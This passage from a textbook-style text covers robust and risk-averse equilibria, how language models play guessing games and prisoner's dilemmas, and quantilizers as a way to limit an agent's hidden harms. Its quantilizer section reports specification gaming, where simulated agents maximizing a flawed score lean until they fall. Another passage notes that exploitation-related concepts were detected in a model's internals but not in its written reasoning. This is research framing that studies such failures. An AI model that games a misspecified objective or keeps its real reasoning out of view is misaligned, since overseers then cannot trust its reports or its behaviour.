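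In all these games, the action that protects an agent also tends to help the others. The worker works, the player contributes, the firm produces less and the car avoids the busiest hours. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) proves a related result, that players in a class of collaborative games leave less of the work to their partners as they become more averse to the risk that a partner changes its behavior.

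Other games don't have this feature. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both players defect at any radius. In the stag hunt from the last chapter, both players hunt hare once the radius exceeds 0.5, and get half as much as they would from hunting stag together. Feik and colleagues say that there is still no full account of when robustness helps everybody.

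### Other ways to doubt an opponent

*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) expresses doubt as a probability instead of a distance. In a safe equilibrium, an opponent tries to minimize the agent's payoff with probability ε and otherwise plays a best response. Ganzfried notes that an opponent who appears irrational may have a different view of the payoffs or be following a different Nash equilibrium.

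His version of Chicken shows how the concept differs from strategic robustness. Two drivers head for a single-lane bridge. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −10. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver goes straight 10% of the time and loses 0.1 on average.

Suppose the first driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the second is hostile and will go straight to cause harm. In a safe equilibrium, a rational second driver goes straight less often, so the overall rate stays at 10% and the first driver has no reason to change. If the chance of hostility is above 10%, a rational second driver can't offset it, so the first driver always swerves and a rational opponent always goes straight. In a strategically robust equilibrium with a radius of 0.05, each driver prepares for the other to go straight 5 percentage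 points more often than expected. Each goes straight only 5% of the time, and the average loss drops to 0.025.

In the crossing game under Ganzfried's safe equilibrium, a car unsure whether the family is rational switches from maintaining speed to decelerating to stopping at the same probabilities as before. But once the car always stops, a rational family crosses, so there is no gridlock. Lanzetti and colleagues object that safe equilibrium doesn't protect against departures from equilibrium, because the equilibrium already includes the hostile moves.

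A safe equilibrium always exists, but Ganzfried proved that finding one is PPAD-hard. His exact algorithm took less than a second on average for two players with 20 actions each, and almost eight minutes for three players with five actions each.

*Downside Risk-Aware Equilibria for Strategic Decision-Making* (Slumbers, Evans and colleagues, 2024) changes how an agent values its payoffs but not how it forecasts its opponent. The agent subtracts a penalty for payoffs below a threshold, which might be a historical average or the return on a safe investment. Unusually high payoffs don't count against an action, as they would under a penalty on all variation. Two other settings determine how heavily the agent weighs the penalty and how fast the penalty grows with the shortfall. With a threshold of 0 and squared shortfalls, a payoff of −50 is penalized 100 times as much as one of −5.

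Slumbers and colleagues proved that such equilibria exist. The threshold resembles an aspiration level, but the agent keeps optimizing after reaching it. The penalty also depends on how often the agent expects bad outcomes. A car that expects the family to cross once in a million approaches would incur almost no penalty for maintaining its speed, even if the true rate were 5%. A radius accounts for this kind of error directly.

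### Exploiting others and staying safe

All these methods protect an agent from opponents who behave unexpectedly. An agent that has good information about an opponent's weaknesses may want to use it, but doing so makes its own play easier to exploit. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors seems to play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

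| Strategy | Average gain if the forecast is right | Average loss to a best-responding opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 0 | 0 |
| Paper two thirds, rock one third | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy gets two thirds of the possible gain with one third of the possible loss. Ganzfried describes a method for finding such compromises, restricted Nash response, which Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling published in 2007. The agent assumes that the opponent follows the forecast with probability p and otherwise best-responds to the agent's strategy. At p = 1, the agent trusts the forecast, and at p = 0, it plays a Nash equilibrium. At some values in between, the agent gives up little of its gain and becomes much harder to exploit. The method applies to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Ganzfried suggests extending it to other games by replacing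 the hostile opponent in a safe equilibrium with one who follows the forecast.

The problem is harder if the opponent reacts to the agent's strategy. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) studies how a rational player can exploit an opponent who makes quantal responses. Best-responding to the opponent's noisy choices can earn the rational player less than a Nash strategy would. The player does better by accounting for how its own strategy affects the opponent's mistakes, and may even use an action that is always worse than another.

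For example, suppose action X gives the agent 0 if the opponent plays A and 10 if it plays B, while action Y always gives −0.1. The opponent loses whatever the agent gains. If the agent always plays X, B is so much worse than A for the opponent that an opponent with λ = 1 almost never plays it, and the agent averages 0.0005. If the agent plays X only 13% of the time and Y otherwise, the opponent loses less on average by playing B. It then plays B 21% of the time, and the agent averages 0.19.

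This strategy depends on the agent's estimate of λ. A fully rational opponent never plays B, so the agent would lose 0.087 per round instead of breaking even. The agent loses money against any opponent whose λ is above about 2. Milec and colleagues proved that finding the most profitable strategy is NP-hard in games with several moves and hidden information, so they tested faster approximate methods. Compared with earlier methods, one of these earned more from noisy opponents and was less exploitable by a rational one.

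The car faces the same trade-off. If it learns that families nearly always wait, it can exploit their caution by maintaining its speed. It gains 1 point over decelerating each time a family waits, but loses 45 each time one doesn't.

### Who chooses the radius

Lanzetti and colleagues treat the radius as a setting to tune. They use one value for all agents to simplify the presentation, although their results allow a different value for each. Velasevic and colleagues let each agent choose its own level of robustness, and even a separate level for each opponent. A car could then trust other cars from the same manufacturer more than it trusts pedestrians. But the manufacturer can set only the car's radius, and can at most estimate how cautious a family will be.

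In the crossing game, that estimate can be rough. If the family waits, the car should decelerate at any radius between 0.022 and 0.64, so a designer who can't decide between 0.1 and 0.3 gets the same behavior from both. A radius of 0.2 also guarantees that a decelerating car averages at least 6.2 as long as no more than 20% of families cross. The range for decelerating depends on the payoffs, however. If the penalty for a low-speed collision were 20 instead of 5, decelerating would be the best choice only between about 0.03 and 0.31.

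Evidence for a very small radius is harder to get. A manufacturer would need to observe families waiting in 137 independent encounters in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 46 cross in front of a car that maintains its speed. Those observations would also come from streets where pedestrians had not yet adapted to the new cars. Nash equilibrium may not be a good starting point for a forecast either. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* compares four game-theoretic models of how drivers and pedestrians behave at crossings without traffic lights, and concludes that their behavior does not match Nash equilibrium.

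Ganzfried suggests basing the probability of irrational behavior on prior beliefs and knowledge of the field, and using larger values where lives are at risk, as in driving. The second suggestion mixes the likelihood of a mistake with the harm it would do. The payoffs in the crossing game already include a loss of 50 for the car in a high-speed collision, so a designer who also raises the probability because collisions are so harmful counts the harm twice.

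The car's decision doesn't take the family's loss into account, because a radius protects only the payoff of the agent that uses it. In a high-speed collision, the car's owner loses 50 and the family loses 100. A public authority that added the two payoffs together would want the car to decelerate once the chance of crossing exceeded 0.7%, instead of 2.2%, and to stop once it exceeded 26%, instead of 64%.

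## Language models in guessing games and repeated dilemmas

Language models, which run most of today's AI agents, have no aspiration level, λ or radius for a designer to set. If a bounded rule describes them, it has to be inferred from how they play.

A rule can describe language models in three senses. In the weakest sense, it matches the average of many models' choices but may not match any single model. It may also match one model across many different games, so an outsider could use it to predict that model's play in a new game. Or it may be the calculation the model carries out before it acts. A good match on average supports only the weakest claim.

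### The guessing game

In the guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. Economists use this game, also called the beauty contest, to measure how many steps ahead people reason, because each step of level-k reasoning leads to a different number.

A level-0 player names a number at random, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects that average and names two thirds of it, about 33. A level-2 player expects everyone to name 33, so it names 22. A level-k player names 50 × (2/3)^k, which gives 15 at level 3, 10 at level 4 and less than 1 at level 10. If players may use fractions, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to name 0, because if they all named the same higher number, one player could win alone by naming a lower one.

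People's explanations often follow this ladder. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) gives examples of how players at each level explain their guesses. A level-1 player predicts that the others will name about 50 to 55 and suggests 35. A level-2 player thinks the others will expect 60 and name 40, and so suggests two thirds of 40, or about 27. The usual ladder starts from 50, which puts 27 between levels 1 and 2, so a guess alone doesn't always reveal a player's level.

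In the related cognitive hierarchy theory, a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) treats the two theories as opposite ends of one scale, with a single parameter for how much weight players give to levels further below their own. Suppose there are three level-1 players for every two at level 0. A level-2 player then expects an average of 40 and names 27 instead of 22. A Poisson distribution of levels with a mean of 1.5 has this ratio, and under it even the deepest reasoners name about 22, because they know that most players haven't reasoned as far. A guess of 22 can therefore come from someone who reasons two steps, or from someone who reasons without limit and judges the other players realistically.

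### What people do, and what they expect of models

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, puts the average human guess at 36.7, citing Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment. No single level in the level-k model produces this number, which is the average of a cluster of guesses between 22 and 33 and a smaller cluster around 50 and above.

The target is two thirds of 36.7, or about 24.5, so in a large group the best level to play is level 2. A player who names 0 does badly, because every number from 1 to 48 is closer.

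People guess differently when they think they are playing against language models. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play in groups of three for a prize of £3. The students chose 29 on average against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose 0 rose from 4.2% against students to 15.3% against the models. Half of the students chose a lower number against the models, but more than a third chose a higher one.

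Barak and Costa-Gomes asked the students to explain their choices. Of the 11 who named 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate by all naming the same number and sharing the prize. This is a strange expectation, because the players can't increase the total prize by cooperating.

The order of the tasks may explain part of the difference, because every student played against people first and could have learned from thinking about the game. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session in which the comparable game against people came before all other tasks, the gap in average guesses fell from 6 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. The rise in guesses of 0 remained about as large, but the evidence for it was weaker, with only 54 students.

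The students were wrong about the models. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both named 50, the average guess of a player who doesn't reason about others. The mistake didn't hurt the students, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who name 50. If the models had both named 0, only students who also named 0 would have won a share of the prize.

### How newer models guess

Later models guess much lower. Teo cites a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which leading models guessed about 18, compared with 37 for people.

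In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models released as recently as July 2026. The models played the guessing game against the recorded choices of people on an online platform for economics experiments, and received the group's average from each earlier round. The table shows the share of sessions that some of the models won.

| Model | Sessions won |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% |
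| GPT-4.1 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% |

Whether 17% is a good result depends on the size of the groups, since six equally skilled players would each win about 17% of the time. But GPT-4.1, an older model that does not reason step by step before it answers, won twice as often as GPT-5.4, which does.

Another part of the benchmark suggests why. Huang and colleagues gave each model the rules, asked for its first guess many times and measured how far its guesses were from people's, using the optimal-transport distance from the last chapter. The distance was 35.5 points for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 34.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and only about 19 for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a model always names 0, its distance equals people's average guess, which is usually around 37, so the three GPT models were probably naming 0 nearly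 every time.

Of the 14 general-purpose models in the benchmark, the five whose first guesses were furthest from people's won 8% to 11% of sessions. Eight of the other nine won 12% to 17%, and the ninth, Llama 3.3, won 6%. One would expect this pattern if some models lose because they treat people as perfectly rational. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the models could have corrected their guesses after seeing earlier averages.

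The harm from this mistake depends on the number of players. Suppose everyone else names the same number and the model names 0. In a group of three, the target is four ninths of the others' number, so the model wins. In a group of four, the target is half of the others' number, so everyone ties. In any larger group, the model loses. An agent that overestimates people can therefore look very capable in a test with one or two opponents but fail in a market with many.

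### Does a model have a level?

A level would be most useful to an outsider if it were a stable property of a model, like a fixed λ. Teo looked for such levels in small models from the Qwen 2.5 family. Larger models generally guessed lower, with large exceptions. The model with 32 billion parameters guessed 44.4 at every temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). This number is not on the ladder that starts from 50, but it is two thirds of two thirds of 100, so it would be level 2 for a player who started from 100.

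The 3-billion-parameter model's guesses averaged 0.9, near the equilibrium, when Teo stored each of its weights in 4 bits. They averaged 44.5 with 8 bits and 39.2 with 16, close to level 0. The precision of the stored weights shouldn't affect how rational a player believes its opponents to be. Teo treats this case as a fault of the compression, and precision had no systematic effect on models of other sizes. But somebody who saw only the guesses would have concluded that the 4-bit version was a much deeper reasoner.

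The models' guesses also lacked the variety of a human group's. Each model mostly guessed one or two numbers, and a higher temperature spread its guesses around those numbers but did not produce the separate clusters that people form. A group of identical agents might therefore match the human average and still behave quite differently from a group of people.

Another weakness of the guessing game as a test is that decades of papers and textbooks explain it. A model that names 0 may be repeating the equilibrium from its training data instead of working through the levels. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) cites earlier work in which models kept playing the familiar strategy after researchers changed the payoffs so that it was no longer correct.

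### Games that tell the levels apart

Zhang and Sarkar designed games to avoid both memorized answers and ambiguous ones. Answers are ambiguous when different levels choose the same action, which happens in many games. Suppose two players divide ten items, and each gets what it claims as long as the claims add up to ten or less. If a level-0 player claims seven, level 1 claims the other three and level 2 claims seven again, so an observer can't tell level 0 from level 2.

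One of their solutions is a game called Ring 11–20. Five players sit in a ring, and each asks for an amount from 1 to 20 and receives it. A player gets 10 extra for asking for exactly 3 less than the left neighbor, and 3 extra for asking for exactly 7 more than the right neighbor. If both neighbors ask for 20, a player does best by asking for 17 and receives 27 in total. If both ask for 11, a player does best by asking for 18 and receives 21.

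A level-0 player requests 20, and players at levels 1 through 9 request 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, respectively. Each level corresponds to a different number. The sequence jumps upward twice, so a model can't find the right answer just by subtracting 3 at each step.

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 on this game and three others. The others were a modified version of Arad and Rubinstein's 11–20 game, an all-pay auction in which both bidders pay their bids whoever wins, and a demand game in which two players make claims on a shared total of 20.

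In one condition, the model received a description of how deeply its opponent reasons, from level 0 to level 9. In the other, it had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves. The opponent's choices were slightly noisy, following a quantal response. The model was correct if it played exactly one level above the opponent. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four models.

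| Game | Told the opponent's level | Shown 30 past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Demand game | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87% | 55–66% |

When the models knew the opponent's level, most could reason to almost any depth. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest accuracy in every game because it usually stopped one level short when the target was above level 4. It was still within one level of the target in at least 91% of trials, and the steps in its written reasoning were nearly always correct best responses.

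These results are evidence against a language model having a fixed level. Level-k theorists usually treat a person's level as a limit on reasoning, and the games researchers designed for people test at most about four steps. But the same language model can play level 2 or level 9, depending on the information it has about its opponent. To predict its action in a new game, an outsider needs to know its beliefs about the other players, which a record of its past levels won't provide.

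The models also made mistakes when they had to judge an opponent for themselves. Against a level-0 opponent, the correct response is a single step of reasoning. The models' written reasoning identified what this opponent would do, but their actions went several steps further, as if the opponent were reasoning too. They recognized a level-9 opponent almost perfectly, but in 64 of 80 trials they chose the level-0 action instead of the correct one, which was often at the edge of the permitted range.

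When the opponent's moves were noisier, accuracy fell further. Each model did better in trials where its written reasoning mentioned that the opponent was also thinking about the model's choice. For Sonnet 4.6, accuracy was 40% in those trials and 19% in the rest. However, only 6% of its trials included such a remark, and easier trials may have prompted more of these remarks.

### Strategies in repeated dilemmas

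The most popular candidate for a bounded rule in repeated games is win-stay, lose-shift, the behavior of a player with a fixed, intermediate aspiration level. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognize this strategy, along with tit-for-tat, always cooperating and always defecting. They used generated examples of each strategy with occasional mistakes, then applied the program to ten-round prisoner's dilemmas between language models.

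Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (47%) and GPT-4o (34%). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most common label was "always cooperate" (32%), followed by win-stay, lose-shift (30%). Mistral Large's play was split fairly evenly among the four strategies. All these models are now old.

The labels are less informative than they look. If two players cooperate in all ten rounds, each of them fits tit-for-tat, always cooperating and win-stay, lose-shift equally well, because these strategies differ only in how they respond to defection. Huynh and colleagues counted such a game toward every strategy that fitted it. They also left out games for which the program's confidence was below 90%, so the percentages exclude the play that was hardest to classify. The program had only four labels, so it couldn't identify any other strategy.

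In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested language models in experiments previously run with people. In rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, the models changed their strategies in response to wins and losses, as people do, and cooperated more when they could expect to meet again. But they followed these patterns more rigidly than people and reacted less when the game changed. This suggests that their behavior loosely resembles win-stay, lose-shift, but does not closely match how people use that rule.

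Experiments by Akata and colleagues (2025) show that a rule fitted to a model's play in one game may not predict its play in another. According to *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), they had GPT-4, Llama-2, Claude-2 and other models play two-player games against each other and against people. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to choose the same action but disagree about which one, and a natural solution is to take turns. The models did worse than people at this kind of coordination, so a rule fitted to their stronger play in the prisoner's dilemma would have overestimated their performance.

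*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies that compared language models with people and finds that, in most kinds of game, models are fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium than people are. These tendencies can conflict. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a more cooperative player is further from the equilibrium, so a designer can't tell from this finding whether to expect more cooperation or less.

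Models can also differ so much in how often they cooperate that an average describes hardly any of them. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso of 25 models in 38 games, in which the most cooperative model cooperated about 48 times as often as the least cooperative.

In the same benchmark, models stopped cooperating in the last round of games with a known end, as backward induction implies they should. But in a ten-round game in which four players contribute to a common pot, Teo's smaller models kept contributing even when the instructions pointed out the final round. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round in the same game, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose.

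### The same game with different numbers and languages

Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten changes none of the incentives. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* to test whether a model has a stable strategy. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3 235B played a total of 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each against copies of itself. The outcomes were penalties, which the researchers multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. The prompts were in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic, and told each model that it was either cooperative or selfish.

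Cooperation changed substantially with the scale of the penalties, often in opposite directions for different models. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more if the prompt called them cooperative, as one would expect.

Several of the bounded rules have trouble explaining these results. A top-k rule predicts no change at all. Quantal response allows the scale to matter, but it does not explain why the word "selfish" makes a model more cooperative when the numbers are small. An analyst could fit a separate λ for every model, scale, language and instruction, but would have no prediction for a new combination.

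Han and colleagues also found that a model's own previous move generally influenced its next move more than its partner's previous move did. This is hard to reconcile with tit-for-tat, which depends only on the partner's move, or with win-stay, lose-shift, which gives the two moves equal weight by cooperating after a round in which both players made the same choice and defecting otherwise. Han and colleagues note that their labels show which strategy a game resembles, not which one the model is following.

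The effect of language is less certain. Huynh and colleagues report in their main text that always defecting was most common in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese, but in their appendix that it was most common in English and that Vietnamese prompts produced the most unconditional cooperation. They suggest that the models absorbed cultural values from texts in each language, but this explanation is premature when the results conflict this much.

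Han and colleagues found a simpler cause for some of the differences. The Arabic and Chinese prompts presented outcomes as penalties but told the model to maximize its reward, so a model that followed the instructions literally might have tried to collect penalties. The error may also have affected the results of the 2025 study, which used the same testing framework. Whether the cause is culture or mistranslation, a model's behavior in one language is weak evidence about its behavior in another.

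### What a model computes

We can't tell from a model's moves alone which calculation produced them. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) examined the internals of a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. The model played 250 prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave a 70% chance that the game would continue after each round.

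Each opponent was a simple program that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, played tit-for-tat or played "grim", which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. The researchers told the model only that its opponent was fixed. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, they interrupted it to ask, as multiple-choice questions, which kind of opponent it faced and which action it would take. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer. The table compares these answers before and after the model reasoned.

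| Opponent | Identified correctly, before and after | Probability of the best action, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2%, 88% | 27%, 83% |
| Always defects | 91%, 96% | 34%, 94% |
| Random | 0%, 26% | 32%, 87% |
| Grim | 10%, 21% | 41%, 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49%, 51% | 71%, 35% |

The model's belief about its opponent usually settled before its choice of action. Against a permanent defector, the belief typically stopped changing 29% of the way through the model's reasoning, but the choice of action didn't settle until almost the end. Changes in the belief also predicted later changes in the action better than the reverse. In one round that the researchers examined closely, deleting a sentence about the opponent's record changed what the model then concluded.

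This looks more like a best response to a guess about the opponent's strategy than like any of the rules in the strategy-recognition studies. In one game against a permanent cooperator, the model cooperated for seven rounds, scoring 3 each time, and then defected for the remaining 23. A win-stay, lose-shift player with an aspiration level between 1 and 3 would have kept cooperating, because 3 exceeds that level. The model switched because defecting scores 5 against an opponent who never retaliates. The main limit on its reasoning was how well it identified the opponent.

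Reasoning made the model's choices worse against tit-for-tat. Once both players have defected for ten rounds, a tit-for-tat player's visible record is identical to a permanent defector's. The model increasingly concluded that it was facing a defector and kept defecting, which produced more of the same evidence. In 95% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong answer, it had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning. The model also expressed less confusion as the game went on, whether or not its belief was correct.

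The model could have tested its belief without giving up many points. With a 70% chance of another round, a player who keeps defecting against tit-for-tat can expect about 3.3 more points. A player who returns to cooperation gets 0 in the first round and 3 in every later one, for an expected total of 7. To test the opponent, the player can cooperate for two rounds and go back to defecting if the opponent hasn't cooperated by then. Against a permanent defector, this lowers the expected total from 3.3 to 1.6. The test is worthwhile if there is at least a 32% chance that the opponent is playing tit-for-tat.

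A person who retaliates only when provoked would leave the same record as the tit-for-tat program, so the model could make the same mistake with a person who is willing to cooperate. Models lose the guessing game because they overestimate how much people reason, while the model loses here because it predicts that its partner will defect regardless of what the model does. Making the model better at calculating best responses would correct neither error, because both come from a wrong belief about the opponent.

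A model's written reasoning may leave out concepts that might matter to its choices. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is disposed to produce. In one round against tit-for-tat, the method detected words related to exploitation 605 tokens (short pieces of text) before the model first wrote one. In 74% of rounds across the experiment, it detected such words when the written reasoning contained none. They were more common against opponents that the model could exploit. The team has not yet tested whether removing these concepts changes the model's choices, so the concepts may influence its decisions or merely accompany them.

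## Several quantilizers in one game

A quantilizer is a design that limits what an agent will do next, which a record of a language model's past play does not do. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016) for cases where an agent's goal leaves out something its designers care about. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

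The designer starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under behavior the designer trusts. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. Suppose the trusted behavior is that of human traders, who are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. With q = 0.1, the agent ranks the plans by expected profit and picks one of the top 100 at random. With q = 1, it imitates the traders. As q approaches 0, it picks the most profitable plan that a trader might have chosen.

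### The guarantee for one agent

Each plan in this example has a base probability of 1 in 1,000. The quantilizer picks each of the top 100 plans with a probability of 1 in 100 and never picks the others, so no plan becomes more than ten times as likely.

The same reasoning works for any base distribution. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Above the cutoff, Q(a) equals D(a)/q. Below the cutoff, it is 0. An action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability, which is at most D(a)/q. Therefore

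Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now suppose each action has a cost c(a), never below zero, that the designer left out of the utility function. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The agent's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of the trusted behavior. If the traders' plans do an average of $50 of unnoticed damage, the agent's plans do an average of at most $500 when q is 0.1. The designer doesn't have to know what the damage is or which plans cause it.

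*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other rule has a better guarantee. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely, all the hidden cost might come from that action. A rule that takes an action no trader would take has no guarantee, because the traders' average cost doesn't limit the cost of that action.

Carey also shows that the guarantee fails if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good. Suppose half the plans have a hidden loss of $1,000 and the other half a hidden gain of $1,000, so the traders' hidden effects average zero. If the losing plans look more profitable, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 loses $1,000 every time. When hidden gains can't exceed some amount G, and the traders' average hidden loss is at most k, the agent's average hidden loss is at most (k + (1 − q)G)/q. In this example, that limit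 is exactly $1,000. If hidden gains have no upper limit, the agent's average hidden loss has none either, unless the agent just imitates the traders.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recorded human play as the base distribution and giving the agents misleading scores. In one task, a robot was supposed to travel forward, but its score depended on how far it leaned forward. Agents that maximized this score leaned until they fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers at the intended goal in all three tasks. However, they clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the guarantee applied in theory.

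A smaller q makes the agent more likely to choose the best plan but weakens the guarantee on hidden costs. If the best plan has a base probability of one in a million, the agent will reliably choose it only if q is about one in a million, and the guarantee then allows hidden costs to rise a millionfold.

### Adding other quantilizers

The guarantee gets weaker when several agents quantilize separately. This follows directly from the definition. If N agents draw their actions independently and have the same q, the probability of any combination of actions is the product of the separate probabilities, so

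Q₁(a₁) × … × Q_N(a_N) ≤ (1/q)^N × D₁(a₁) × … × D_N(a_N)

Suppose a market crashes only if two trading agents both sell a large holding on the same day. Human traders in their positions would each do this 1% of the time, so the base chance of a crash is 1 in 10,000. If selling is among the most profitable 10% of plans for both agents and q is 0.1, each agent sells 10% of the time, and the chance of a crash rises to 1 in 100.

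Each designer could correctly say that, given how the other agent behaves, their own agent made the crash only ten times as likely. Together, the two agents made it 100 times as likely. The table shows how the effect grows with the number of agents that must act together.

| Agents needed | Base chance | Highest chance with q = 0.1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 times |
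| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 times |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 times |

Harms that add up don't have this problem. If every large sale does the same damage regardless of what the other agents do, total expected damage rises at most tenfold, however many agents there are. The larger increase occurs when harm requires a combination of actions. In a market with ten such agents, where any two sales on the same day cause a crash, the chance of a crash can rise from 0.4% to 26%.

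The effect is most extreme in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose people cooperate 90% of the time, and two quantilizers use this as their base distribution. Defecting always gives a higher payoff than cooperating, so with q = 0.1 it fills the entire top tenth of the distribution. Both agents therefore always defect. Mutual defection rises from 1% of games to 100%, and the average payoff falls from 2.89 to 1.

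These calculations assume that the agents draw their actions independently. If the two trading agents are copies of one program and use the same random numbers, they always make the same choice, so the chance of a crash can reach 1 in 10.

People's choices may not be independent either. Suppose two drivers who meet at a single-lane bridge use hand signals to decide who goes first. Each goes first half the time, and they never go together. If two cars imitate these frequencies but ignore the signals, both drive onto the bridge in a quarter of their encounters. This happens even with q = 1, when neither car optimizes anything. The base distribution has to describe how people respond to each other, not just how often each person takes each action.

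A designer who controls all the agents can restore the original guarantee by treating them as one quantilizer that ranks joint plans and draws from the top tenth. Designers who work separately would have to raise q, and they would need to know how many other quantilizers there are. To keep harm at most ten times as likely, two agents each need a q of about 0.32, and ten agents each need about 0.79, which is close to plain imitation. Even one agent faces this problem if it quantilizes separately each day, because harm that requires a particular action on two days can become 100 times as likely.

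### When others respond to the policy

The single-agent guarantee assumes that each action has a fixed cost. If another agent can observe or predict the quantilizer's policy, the cost of an action may depend on how often the quantilizer takes it.

Suppose human guards at a warehouse patrol the yard on 20% of nights and stay indoors on the rest. A thief who knows this stays away, because a 20% chance of arrest is too high. A robot guard uses the human guards' behavior as its base distribution and ranks its actions by how much stock it can check, so staying indoors ranks above patrolling. With q = 0.5, it stays indoors every night.

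The probability of staying indoors has risen only from 80% to 100%, well within the twofold limit. But the thief notices the change and comes every night. Thefts rise from zero to one a night, which is more than any multiple of the original number. The guarantee would have held if the thief's behavior had stayed the same.

The limit on the agent's own actions holds whatever other agents do. If human drivers maintain their speed at a crossing 20% of the time, a self-driving car with q = 0.5 and the same base distribution does so at most 40% of the time. The designer can calculate this without knowing how pedestrians think or what they expect of the car. In this respect, a quantilizer is more predictable than a best responder, but its designer can't use the limit on its actions to calculate a limit on harm without knowing how others will respond.

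### An equilibrium for agents that don't maximize

A Nash equilibrium assumes that every player maximizes. Higher-order game theory replaces this assumption with a more general description of an agent. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2014) starts with an agent's context, a function that gives the result of each of the agent's options when the other players' actions stay the same. A selection function takes this context and returns the set of options that the agent finds acceptable. It is called "higher-order" because it takes another function as its input.

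A maximizer's selection function returns the options with the highest payoff, and a satisficer's returns all those that meet its standard. One example in the paper is a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine. Agents that accept their k best actions or aim for a target range also fit the definition.

A combination of actions is a selection equilibrium if every player's action is acceptable to that player, given what the others do. This is a pure Nash equilibrium if all the players are maximizers, and a satisficing equilibrium if they are top-k agents.

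The crossing game from an earlier chapter shows how the definition works with different kinds of agent. Here the car is a satisficer that accepts any payoff of at least 5, and the family is a maximizer.

| Outcome | Car's payoff | Acceptable to the car? | Best response for the family? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car maintains speed, family waits | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Car decelerates, family waits | 9 | Yes | Yes |
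| Car stops, family waits | 0 | No | No |
| Car maintains speed, family crosses | −50 | No | No |
| Car decelerates, family crosses | −5 | No | No |
| Car stops, family crosses | 0 | No | Yes |

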